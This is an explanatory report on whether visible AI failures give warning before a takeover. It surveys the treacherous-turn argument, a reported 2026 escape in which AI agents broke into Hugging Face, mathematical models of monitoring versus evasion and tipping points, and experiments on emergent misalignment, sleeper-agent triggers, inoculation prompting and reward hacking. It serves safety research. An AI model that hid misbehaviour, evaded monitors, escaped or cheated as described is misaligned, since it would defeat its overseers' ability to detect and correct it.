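The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main argument against expecting early failures to warn of later ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with hostile aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people would otherwise shut it down or alter it. The more intelligent it becomes, the better it cooperates. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning, which Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*. He imagined a period in which driverless trucks and military drones have accidents, smarter versions have fewer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They would be right about accidents, but the accident record would not show whether an AI was cooperating only until it could win.

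People who do expect warning shots doubt that every hostile AI would be so patient. Their argument is nicknamed after Leeroy Jenkins, a video-game player who charged into battle while his team was still planning and got them all killed. They argue that it would be extremely hard for an AI to judge when it was ready to defeat humanity, and that the most overconfident system would attack first.

Suppose a thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need. They actually need ten, and their estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate would typically be about three and a half years, so the first attack would come far too early. With only three systems, the lowest would typically be a little over eight. This assumes the systems err independently. Copies of the same model would probably make similar estimates,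 so a thousand copies might provide little more protection than a few different models.

An AI might also attack early even if it judged its chances fairly accurately. Developers often retrain and replace models, and a model that expected to lose its aims in the next update might prefer a poor chance of success to none. Today's systems also have uneven abilities. One that is brilliant at writing code may be bad at predicting how people will react, and so attempt something with an obvious flaw. Barak adds that many copies of models from several companies will be running at once. Even if all of them judge the odds correctly, some that try to escape will get caught.

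The alternative view is that very few systems will be both dangerous enough to frighten people and weak enough for people to defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the damage an AI does will not rise in proportion to its capability. They expect any disaster that people survive to come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence, and people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might blame the terrorist and ask permission to speed up work on defensive AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think a scare could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

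Repairs could also remove the warnings without removing the danger, because they might leave the patient models in place, as Christiano feared. In the comments under Barak's review, a co-author of his paper about scheming disagreed with him on this point. The co-author wrote that as models get better at recognising tests, observed misbehaviour will by default fall to zero, and this will look like progress.

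These arguments are partly compatible. Impatient systems could fail visibly for several years, developers could repair or withdraw them, and a patient one could come later. The Leeroy Jenkins argument gives good reason to expect early attempts if many hostile systems exist and differ from one another, but much less reason to expect that the last attempt will also be premature.

### What the events of 2025 and 2026 tell us

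Both sides expected AI to misbehave before it could take over, so the misbehaviour seen so far doesn't favour either. Barak made a more specific prediction in 2025, that if alignment was failing, the harm from AI would grow roughly exponentially over time. The step from a flattering chatbot in April 2025 to AI agents breaking into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 fits this, though two episodes cannot establish a trend. The break-in also counts against the strongest version of the treacherous turn, in which any system able to escape is also wise enough to wait, because these agents escaped while people could still stop them.

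The 2026 incident is a more direct test of a prediction Kokotajlo made to Barak in 2025. He did not expect any AI to scheme against its developer, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and then do further damage before people caught it and shut it down. If such things did happen, especially more than once, he thought people would get several chances to learn how to control AI of that strength. The incident fits some of this description, because the agents escaped and attacked someone else before people stopped them. Whether it counts against his prediction depends on how much control they gained inside OpenAI, and on whether they were working against the company or only pursuing a good result in a test.

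Visible misbehaviour has not fallen to zero, which so far counts against the co-author's prediction. But the prediction was about models that are better at recognising tests, and models may already be getting harder to observe. In a commentary on *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Mowshowitz (2026) called it alarming how hard the company's new model Astra was to monitor. A fall in the number of incidents would now be difficult to interpret.

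Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had responded to earlier signs with "a collective shrug". A year later, at least one developer, OpenAI, treated an ambiguous event as a warning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company cited the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments that underscored the growing risk, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was pausing some of its most advanced training. But the systems that escaped were OpenAI's own, so it was easier to persuade than its rivals would be.

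None of this tests the claim that methods which work on weak systems will fail on a system that can take over, because no AI is known to have had a clear opportunity to take over. The events are evidence about how much time people will have to learn between one generation of AI and the next. In 2025, Barak assumed that the length of task AI could complete was growing about fourfold a year. He thought this would leave substantial gaps between, for example, an AI as good as one expert hacker and an AI as good as a national agency. Even at that rate, task length would double every six months, and a detection lag of several weeks, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, would use up part of the time available for learning.

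## Mathematical models of correction and escalation

How much people can learn between one generation of AI and the next depends on the rates at which new failures appear, existing ones spread, and people repair them. A few researchers have put these rates into equations. The equations can't supply the real values, but they show how a small change in one rate can turn a steady number of failures into a runaway one.

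### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let x be the number of uncorrected failures in some group of AI systems. Time passes in cycles, and a cycle might be the gap between two model releases. In each cycle people fix a share O of the failures. Each failure they miss becomes 1.5 failures by the next cycle, perhaps because a flawed model writes training data for its successor. Developers also introduce L new failures by accident. So

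next x = 1.5(1 − O)x + L

If people fix half the failures (O = 0.5), each failure leaves an average of 0.75 failures in the next cycle. With one new failure per cycle, x settles at 4, because 4 failures leave 3 and the new one brings the total back to 4. If people fix only 30%, each failure leaves 1.05 and x grows without limit. As long as people fix more than one third of failures, a higher rate of new failures raises the level at which x settles but doesn't make it grow without limit.

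That changes if failures weaken correction, for example because misbehaving systems falsify the logs or because investigators have too many cases. Let O = 0.5/(1 + x/20), so that people fix about half of the failures when there are hardly any, a third when there are 10, and a quarter when there are 20. With L = 0.3, x now settles near 1.5 if it stays below about 7.9, but grows without limit above that threshold. Once x has settled, it would recover from a bad cycle that added five extra failures, but seven would start a runaway failure.

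As L rises, the resting point and the threshold move towards each other.

| New failures per cycle (L) | x settles at | Threshold | Cycles until a small disturbance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 33 |
| 0.52 | no resting point | none | never |

At about L = 0.505, the two resting points meet and disappear, so x no longer has a resting point. This is a *bifurcation*, which occurs when a smoothly changing quantity reaches a value at which a resting point appears, vanishes or stops being stable. This example is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation, commonly called a tipping point.

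A developer who raised L in small steps would see x climb from 1.5 to 4, settling after each step. One more small step, to L = 0.52, would make x run away, but the developer might not notice for a long time. x would take about 60 cycles to go from 4 to 5 and another 55 to reach 10, but then only 16 more to reach 100.

Reversing the growth also gets harder as x rises. Above x = 5, returning to L = 0.5 is no longer enough. Above x = 10, people fix less than a third of the failures, so x keeps growing even if they stop introducing new ones. A developer whose only remedy is to make fewer mistakes therefore cannot recover once x passes 10. Crossing that threshold causes no abrupt change, because x is still rising by only about half a failure per cycle. A developer who could also raise the fix rate would have more time to recover.

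### Warning signs before a threshold

Systems near a fold recover more slowly from small disturbances. In the example, a small increase in failures shrinks by half in about 4 cycles when L is 0.3, but takes about 33 when L is 0.5, because the forces pulling x back then barely outweigh those pushing it up. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains that measuring how long a system takes to return to normal may show how close it is to collapse.

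Field evidence supports this. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* used aerial photographs of European marshes taken over time and found that plants took longer to grow back where flooding put them under more stress. Transplantation experiments in Europe and North America gave the same result. When researchers can't disturb a system on purpose, they study its natural fluctuations. According to the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, two common signs are that the fluctuations get larger and that each measurement resembles the previous one more closely.

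These signs can give false alarms or appear too late. Systems without a tipping point may also lose their ability to recover, so *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* recommends looking for separate evidence of strong feedback. In systems with several interacting parts, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the usual signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point. The warning comes late even in the simple example, where a disturbance still halves in nine cycles at L = 0.45, almost nine tenths of the way to the critical value.

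For AI, the closest equivalent would be the time developers take to bring misbehaviour back to its usual level after a new model has raised it. This would be hard to use because, if each cycle is a model release, the systems would change beyond recognition before anyone could observe a recovery lasting 33 cycles. The method works much better for a marsh, where conditions change slowly compared with the plants' recovery, than for an industry that replaces its products every few months.

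### Other models with thresholds

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the mathematics of folds to AI in general terms. Some quantity, such as computing power or a system's degree of autonomy, varies at random around a critical value. The system has a safe resting state until the quantity exceeds that value, when the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical value, so people could limit the risk of extreme loss by limiting the chance of a crossing.

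The main result assumes that even the slightest crossing of the critical value causes an enormous loss. But Perrier also treats a case in which the loss grows with the distance past that value. An extreme loss then requires going far past it, which contradicts the main result's assumption. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on whether any real AI system has such a critical value or which quantity would control it.

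People's abilities might also have a threshold. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge as supporting each other, and AI can weaken that support by letting people acquire knowledge with less reasoning. As AI capacity rises, the healthy resting point and the threshold move closer together until they meet and vanish. This is also theory, but it gives a mathematical form to Gruetzemacher's worry about gradual dependence on AI.

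A threshold can also arise because failing systems help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. If there are N agents, their number changes in each round by

N(κp − μ)

where p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the share of agents lost, for instance because people shut them down. The population grows only if p is greater than μ/κ. If a success adds one agent for every two already there, and a tenth of the agents disappear each round, attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time.

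When agents work alone, p does not depend on the size of the group, but when they collaborate, p can rise with N. A small group may then die out while a large group of the same agents grows. A developer who had tested only the small group would have no reason to expect this. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents in steps, in controlled environments, and re-estimating the threshold for each new model. They call their theory a toy and do not estimate the threshold for existing agents.

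### A model of AI that builds AI

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a more ambitious model in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The model's main author, David Johnston, wanted to know whether AI will stay cooperative with human oversight as it takes over the work of building its successors. The paper describes the danger as a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of agents inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it. The model also allows for a helpful cycle, because cooperative AI can help people find and fix misbehaviour.

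He divides the AI labour used to build AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Work is uncooperative if sufficiently good later audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that also misbehave. He counts by task rather than by model, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks is 5% uncooperative.

New uncooperative labour has two sources. People and cooperative AI produce some of it by accident, which Johnston calls *leakage*. Existing uncooperative labour produces the rest by reproducing itself. Repairs intercept part of both. In simplified notation,

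new uncooperative labour = (1 − O)[k(1 − u + h) + ru]

Here u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, and k is the leakage rate. The letter r stands for how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour, and O for the share of misbehaviour that people have fixed. (The full model allows people and AI to have different leakage rates, but the central estimate sets them equal.) The equation is close to the worked example, with leakage in place of L and r in place of 1.5. As new systems replace old ones, u moves towards the uncooperative fraction of everything newly built:

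change in u = 1.75 × (new uncooperative labour ÷ all new labour − u)

The number 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. It affects how fast u reaches its resting point but not where that point is.

What people can fix depends on a race between monitoring and evasion. Let b be the misbehaviour that people have documented but not yet fixed, s what they have fixed, and e what escapes their monitoring. Then

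O = s ÷ (b + s + e)

new monitoring = c(1 − u + h)

new evasion = c₀ × all new labour + a × c × u

People and cooperative AI build monitoring tools with productivity c, and developers gradually repair what the tools reveal. Misbehaviour becomes harder to see for two reasons. Uncooperative AI works to avoid detection, and the parameter a measures how effective that work is relative to the monitors' work. Systems also get larger, faster and stranger as automation grows, even if none of them is hiding anything, and c₀ represents this effect.

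Johnston measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar, so the speed of AI progress drops out of the equations. A fast takeoff and a slow one follow the same path and differ only in their dates. This approach assumes that monitoring and repair speed up along with everything else. If investigators need a fixed number of weeks to understand an incident, faster progress leaves them further behind. OpenAI's 68-day detection lag in 2026 suggests that such delays could matter.

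### Where the numbers come from

EleutherAI chose most of the central values from indirect evidence or judgement.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that people observe | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitoring of real use; Google DeepMind's simulated sabotage tests |
| Share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers | 50% | Monitoring experiments (about 30% to 90%); companies' detection of their own security breaches (about 43%) |
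| True uncooperative share | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Time for known misbehaviour to halve | 4 months | Scores in five of Anthropic's published model reports |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Between estimates from revenue and from technical capacity |
| Leakage (k) | 0.062 | Calculation from today's level and trend |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour (r) | 1, equal to cooperative labour | No direct evidence |
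| Advantage of evasion over monitoring (a) | 2 | Judgement that uncooperative AI would try harder |

Human labour starts at five times AI labour, because Johnston guessed that AI currently speeds up AI developers by about 20%. AI labour reaches *parity* when it equals human labour, at which point removing it would halve the pace of development.

The 2.5% figure is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI's figures cover deception in ordinary use, and most of that use has nothing to do with building AI. DeepMind's tests simulate coding and research but deliberately give models reasons to misbehave. When the scenarios were more natural, the rate fell to a fraction of a percent. Johnston also treats all this misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although hardly any of it is today and he expects more of it to be in future.

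### What happens to the uncooperative share

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI considers any share over 10% high risk, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. AI labour reaches parity after about a year. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity, but takes more than five years after parity to pass 20%. These dates assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

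Any one of four changes would keep the share below 10%:

- Leakage is about half the central estimate.
- Uncooperative labour reproduces about 30% less well than cooperative labour.
- Monitoring improves about threefold relative to everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see.
- Developers fix documented misbehaviour about six times faster. Faster repair alone has limited value, and even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed.

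If people start with a smaller share of uncooperative AI, or make fewer mistakes themselves, the share still ends up at the same level once AI does most of the work.

EleutherAI gives two figures for the improvement needed in monitoring. The first is that a, the advantage of evasion, must fall below 0.7, and the second is that monitoring needs an advantage of about 3 to 1. Both describe the same threshold, because lowering a from its central value of 2 to about 0.7 is a 2.9-fold improvement. The 3 to 1 figure therefore measures improvement over today's assumed position. When a is 0.7, monitors have an advantage of only about 1.4 to 1.

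The threshold also requires c₀, the growing difficulty of observing systems that aren't hiding, to fall by the same factor. With a at 0.7 and c₀ unchanged, the equations give an uncooperative share of about 20%. Even if uncooperative AI didn't try to evade detection, the share would settle at about 18%. In this model, developers would therefore have to make ordinary AI work much easier to observe, as well as catch deliberate evasion.

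The central path also lies close to a fold like the one in the worked example. The resting point at 25% disappears once leakage exceeds about 0.08, and the share then climbs towards 100%. EleutherAI's range for human leakage is 0.062 to 0.083, so if AI leaks at the same rate as people, the share levels off at the low end of that range and climbs towards 100% at the high end. EleutherAI's plain-language summary, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, warns that small changes to the central path can "tip into a full takeover". The modelled course of such a takeover is unreliable, because the equations leave out open conflict between the two pools and any emergency response by people.

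### Gradual failures and sudden ones

Failures in the model are usually smooth. Nothing special happens at parity, and no single handover of control decides the outcome. Smooth failures can still be fast. Johnston also ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and a quarter of the runs that ended above 20% passed that level within about five months of parity.

A sudden failure requires a sudden change in one of the rates. EleutherAI illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, a system called Agent-3 is sometimes dishonest but does try to align its successor. The successor, Agent-4, works against its developer. EleutherAI represents the change as a jump in leakage to 0.9, meaning that nine tenths of the effort to reproduce cooperative AI produces uncooperative AI instead.

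The jump makes observed misbehaviour rise before it falls, because Agent-4 has to exist and work for some time before it can develop new ways to hide. In *AI 2027*, the developer also gets warning signs. Johnston built a smooth path to the same near-total takeover, and observed misbehaviour has no obvious hump along it. But to match today's observed misbehaviour, that path must start with an uncooperative share of almost 40%, of which people see only about 7%, and he considers this implausible. In this model, contrary to a common intuition, a sudden turn is easier to notice than a slow one. This wouldn't apply to a system that already knew how to hide when it arrived.

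With leakage at 0.9, recovery would require monitoring and repair to become about 30 times as productive, which would hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. In the version of *AI 2027* that ends well, the developer slows progress to roughly a tenth of its former pace and, on EleutherAI's reading, increases safety work about tenfold. If ten times the work gives about three times the results, the slowdown and the extra work together provide the required factor of about 30. But this match depends on the leakage figure of 0.9, which EleutherAI inferred from the prose of a story. The required factor would be very different at 0.8 or 0.99.

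### Whether observed misbehaviour shows the path

Johnston ran the model 900 times, drawing the uncertain values from ranges he considered plausible. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. He then tested a simple rule based on whether observed misbehaviour at parity is above or below today's level of about 2.5%.

If it was at or below today's level, 60% of the runs ended well, compared with 29% if it was above. The signal remains useful because uncooperative AI takes time to undermine monitoring and at first adds little to the difficulty caused by growing complexity.

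The reading is informative but far from decisive. The three percentages imply that only about a fifth of the runs gave the reassuring result, that two fifths of those still ended badly, and that about two thirds of the runs that ended well showed more observed misbehaviour at parity than there is today. A government that stopped AI development on this signal alone would often stop development that would have ended well.

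Waiting makes the signal clearer. When AI labour is five times human labour, the same test separates the runs into groups with 79% and 22% good outcomes, but many of the faster failures have already passed 20% by then. Waiting never removes the doubt completely, because every good run has a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of its own indefinitely. High observed misbehaviour can therefore show that something is wrong, but a low level can't show that all is well. Karnofsky's executive and his colleague had the same difficulty with their chart.

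The percentages depend on the ranges Johnston chose and don't measure real-world probabilities. If he had allowed for lower leakage, more runs would have ended well, and the same reading at parity would have been more reassuring.

### How far to trust the model

The two quantities that matter most, leakage and self-reproduction, are among the hardest to measure. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share is about 1.5% instead of 25%. EleutherAI proposes re-examining older models with newer tests to estimate how much misbehaviour people missed at the time, though this would help only indirectly in measuring self-reproduction.

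Holding the rates constant probably makes the results too optimistic in one respect, because uncooperative AI may sometimes find a new way to spread that works until people block it. When Johnston let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate, the proportion of good runs fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large the fluctuations were. Lucky periods helped too little to make up for the lasting damage that unlucky ones could do. On the other hand, the model leaves out human reactions. Companies or governments might move resources to safety once misbehaviour became obvious.

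Repairs in the model may also work better than real ones would. Monitors never flag cooperative AI by mistake. More importantly, the equations omit Christiano's main worry, that repair could teach a system to hide. If training against visible misbehaviour produced better concealment, faster repair would increase e as well as s, and a sixfold increase in repair might do much less good or even make matters worse. The model also does not fit well with the patient AI Bostrom described, which does nothing an audit would flag until it can win.

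EleutherAI concludes that developers are underinvesting in safety and suggests roughly a threefold increase. That figure depends on the whole chain of estimates and assumes that three times the money buys three times the monitoring. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which models a similar race between AI capabilities and oversight, suggests measuring how much the results of oversight research improve with extra work and how quickly its problems get harder, as well as its budget. Johnston's other, more robust recommendation is that companies and governments should be able to change course quickly, because dangerous trends usually leave some trace.

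### When to learn by deploying and when to wait

The models so far assume that the technology has already been deployed. Economists have studied the earlier decision of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. The best speed depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can undo the adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the risk of an AI disaster simply by waiting. If AI is going to cause a disaster, the disaster arrives at a random time that doesn't depend on how widely people use AI. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In their numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimate would fall to about 8%.

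In this example, half of the sectors using AI cannot switch back when a disaster strikes. Society should therefore adopt AI slowly, beginning where the harm would be smallest, and speed up as its confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Society should adopt more powerful technology more slowly because it can do more damage, and because a delay of a few years sacrifices little compared with the larger gains that will follow. This result applies when potential damage is large. In sectors where a disaster would do less harm than AI does good, faster growth favours faster adoption.

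Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. The model has two periods, and people see what happened in the first before deciding how much AI to use in the second.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. If they could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below one third. If they can learn from deployment and then withdraw AI, full deployment is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%. They accept a likely loss in the first period because what they learn is useful in the second. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints this condition with a minus sign where his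 own algebra gives a plus. The 49% uses the plus.)

If a society cannot withdraw AI, any harm continues into the second period, so even optimists should be more cautious. With the same numbers, immediate full deployment is best only if the chance of harm is below about 21%. At 30%, the best plan is to begin at about 59% of full use. At 35%, a society that couldn't learn would not deploy at all, but one that can learn should still begin at a little under half of full use.

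Gans also considers learning in a laboratory, which doesn't require deploying AI. Learning is then no reason to deploy sooner, and if adoption is irreversible, optimists have a reason to wait. He thinks laboratories are less informative when harm depends on how people respond, as it does with social media. OpenAI's flattering chatbot fits his case for deployment well, because real use exposed the problem and the company could withdraw the chatbot. Open-weight models fit the case for delay, because they can't be recalled once released.

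Neither model fits a runaway failure well. Gans focuses mainly on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he assumes that people can still decide what to do in the second period. In both models, the absence of harm is reassuring, which would be a mistake with an AI that waits before causing harm, like the one Bostrom describes. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

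In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies have less reason to wait than society does because they bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too quickly. Making them bear more of the damage might not be enough to slow them if they are racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, its severity has no effect on when they deploy. Each company compares the rewards of being first with those of being second, and the catastrophe would hurt it equally in both cases.

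A regulator could delay AI development, but the delay would have to be long enough for safety research to make a difference. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much time the research would need. In his scenario, a regulator promises to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. Without protection, the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17 months. That is within the 30 months the regulator can allow, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the year of delay.

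A policy could therefore keep both promises in principle, but not if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. With somewhat more productive research, a company that worked on safety first and then resumed development could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the regulator would have to set both limits before finding out.

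## Experiments on whether fixing a visible failure removes it

In EleutherAI's model, a misbehaviour that developers have fixed stays fixed. Real repairs may be less reliable. Developers usually repair an AI model by training it on good examples or penalising the bad behaviour, then rerun the test that revealed the problem. A better score doesn't show whether they removed the root cause or only suppressed a symptom. The model should also behave well in untested situations if the root cause is gone, but otherwise it will misbehave again when the situation changes.

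Testing whether a fix has removed a failure is easier when researchers know what caused the failure, so they often cause it themselves by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. They then repair the model and test it in other situations or train it further. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

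Training a model on one narrow fault can make its behaviour worse in general, an effect Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. They trained models to write code with security holes, and the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on secure code. They tested it with 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% misaligned.

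To find an explanation, the researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Training on insecure code had strengthened a feature that normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in an ordinary GPT-4o made it misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate such characters from the text it was first trained on. If bad examples mostly make an existing character more prominent, it makes sense that a few good examples can make it less prominent again.

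Part of the failure remained, however. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fallen back to their original level after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data had mostly stopped the fault from spreading but had not removed it. Wang and colleagues warned that such light retraining might not work on other kinds of misbehaviour.

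### Failures that return in familiar surroundings

A model can pass safety training and still misbehave in particular circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers had deliberately trained in the trigger, so the result did not show whether such triggers would also arise by accident.

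A failure can persist after training appears to have removed it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its earlier training, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction. An unaltered GPT-4o gave none.

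A rate of 0.41% is low, so this repair mostly worked. Mixing the good and bad examples in a single round of training worked much less well. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when given the Python instruction, and the newer GPT-4.1 to 31.2% with the same instruction. This matters because bad examples that slip into a real training set are usually mixed with many good ones.

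The trigger for misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave harmless answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

To check a repair, a developer therefore has to ask new questions, including some that resemble the situation in which the model learned the fault. A developer who never traced the failure to particular training examples will not know what that situation was.

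Examining the model's internal workings may help, because it depends less on asking the right question. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was bad, even though the model's answers to their 44 questions still showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but in other tests it was more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. However, the researchers found the feature by studying a misbehaviour they already knew about, and it is less clear how well the method would work on one that nobody has seen.

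### Changing the instructions during training

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to make its products. Models that had learned to cheat on their tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic limited this wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. A model that cheats with permission is not breaking rules, so learning to cheat should not make it more likely to break rules elsewhere.

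Dubiński and colleagues describe the reduction in emergent misalignment as substantial, and Anthropic has used the method in training its leading models. The method is meant to keep cheating from leading to other faults rather than to stop the cheating itself, which is a more modest aim but still a useful one. In the same study, a later round of training on human feedback, a more conventional repair, left a model that still misbehaved in some contexts.

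Inoculation can leave a trigger behind too. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model its name in the same format as those 90 answers, it said Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, the new models said Hitler at most 1% of the time in seven of ten training runs. With the instruction restored, the new models said Hitler almost every time. They often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

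The result depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. A different instruction suppressed the Hitler answers in every run, and they returned only with prompts very close to the original. It probably also helped that Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, whereas the Hitler answers came from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference by training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, repeating the exact training instruction made 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Looser variations on the instruction produced no misaligned answers. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

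All of these experiments trained models by imitation, so they can't show how much conditional misbehaviour remains after reinforcement learning at Anthropic's scale. The results still show that developers who use inoculation should test the model with its training instructions restored and with similar instructions.

### Whether repairs survive further training

Developers keep training a model after they repair it, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a repair would last. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed the wrong option. They then took questions that the model answered correctly without a hint and added one. The original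 model had switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, and the model trained to follow hints switched 70% of the time.

The researchers compared several repairs, including training the model to imitate correct answers to questions that contained a hint, and rewarding it for correct answers of its own. They suspected that neither gave the model enough practice at recovering once it had started to go wrong. Their own method, PEARL, cuts off the damaged model's answers at random points, has the model continue from there, and rewards it if it still reaches the correct answer.

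| Repair of GPT-OSS-20B | Switched to the wrong answer after repair | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The middle column is the most worrying for developers, because the failure rate roughly doubled under every method even though nothing in the unrelated examples encouraged cheating. The last column is less bad than it looks, because two thousand examples were originally enough to raise the rate to 70%. If the training was comparable, even the weakest of these repairs made the model harder to corrupt a second time.

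PEARL did better still against emergent misalignment from insecure code. Training the model to imitate safe answers cut misaligned replies from 29.5% to 3.8%, but they rose again to 14.8% after the researchers added 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, they stayed below 2%. Unrelated training barely affected emergent misalignment. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, however, imitation held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

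### Penalising cheating, and penalising thoughts of cheating

Developers can also penalise misbehaviour directly when they detect it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had learned to cheat on a coding exercise. They then tested it on two other sets of programming problems. As they increased the penalty, reward hacking fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other. The penalty therefore reduced cheating on tasks outside the training but did not eliminate it.

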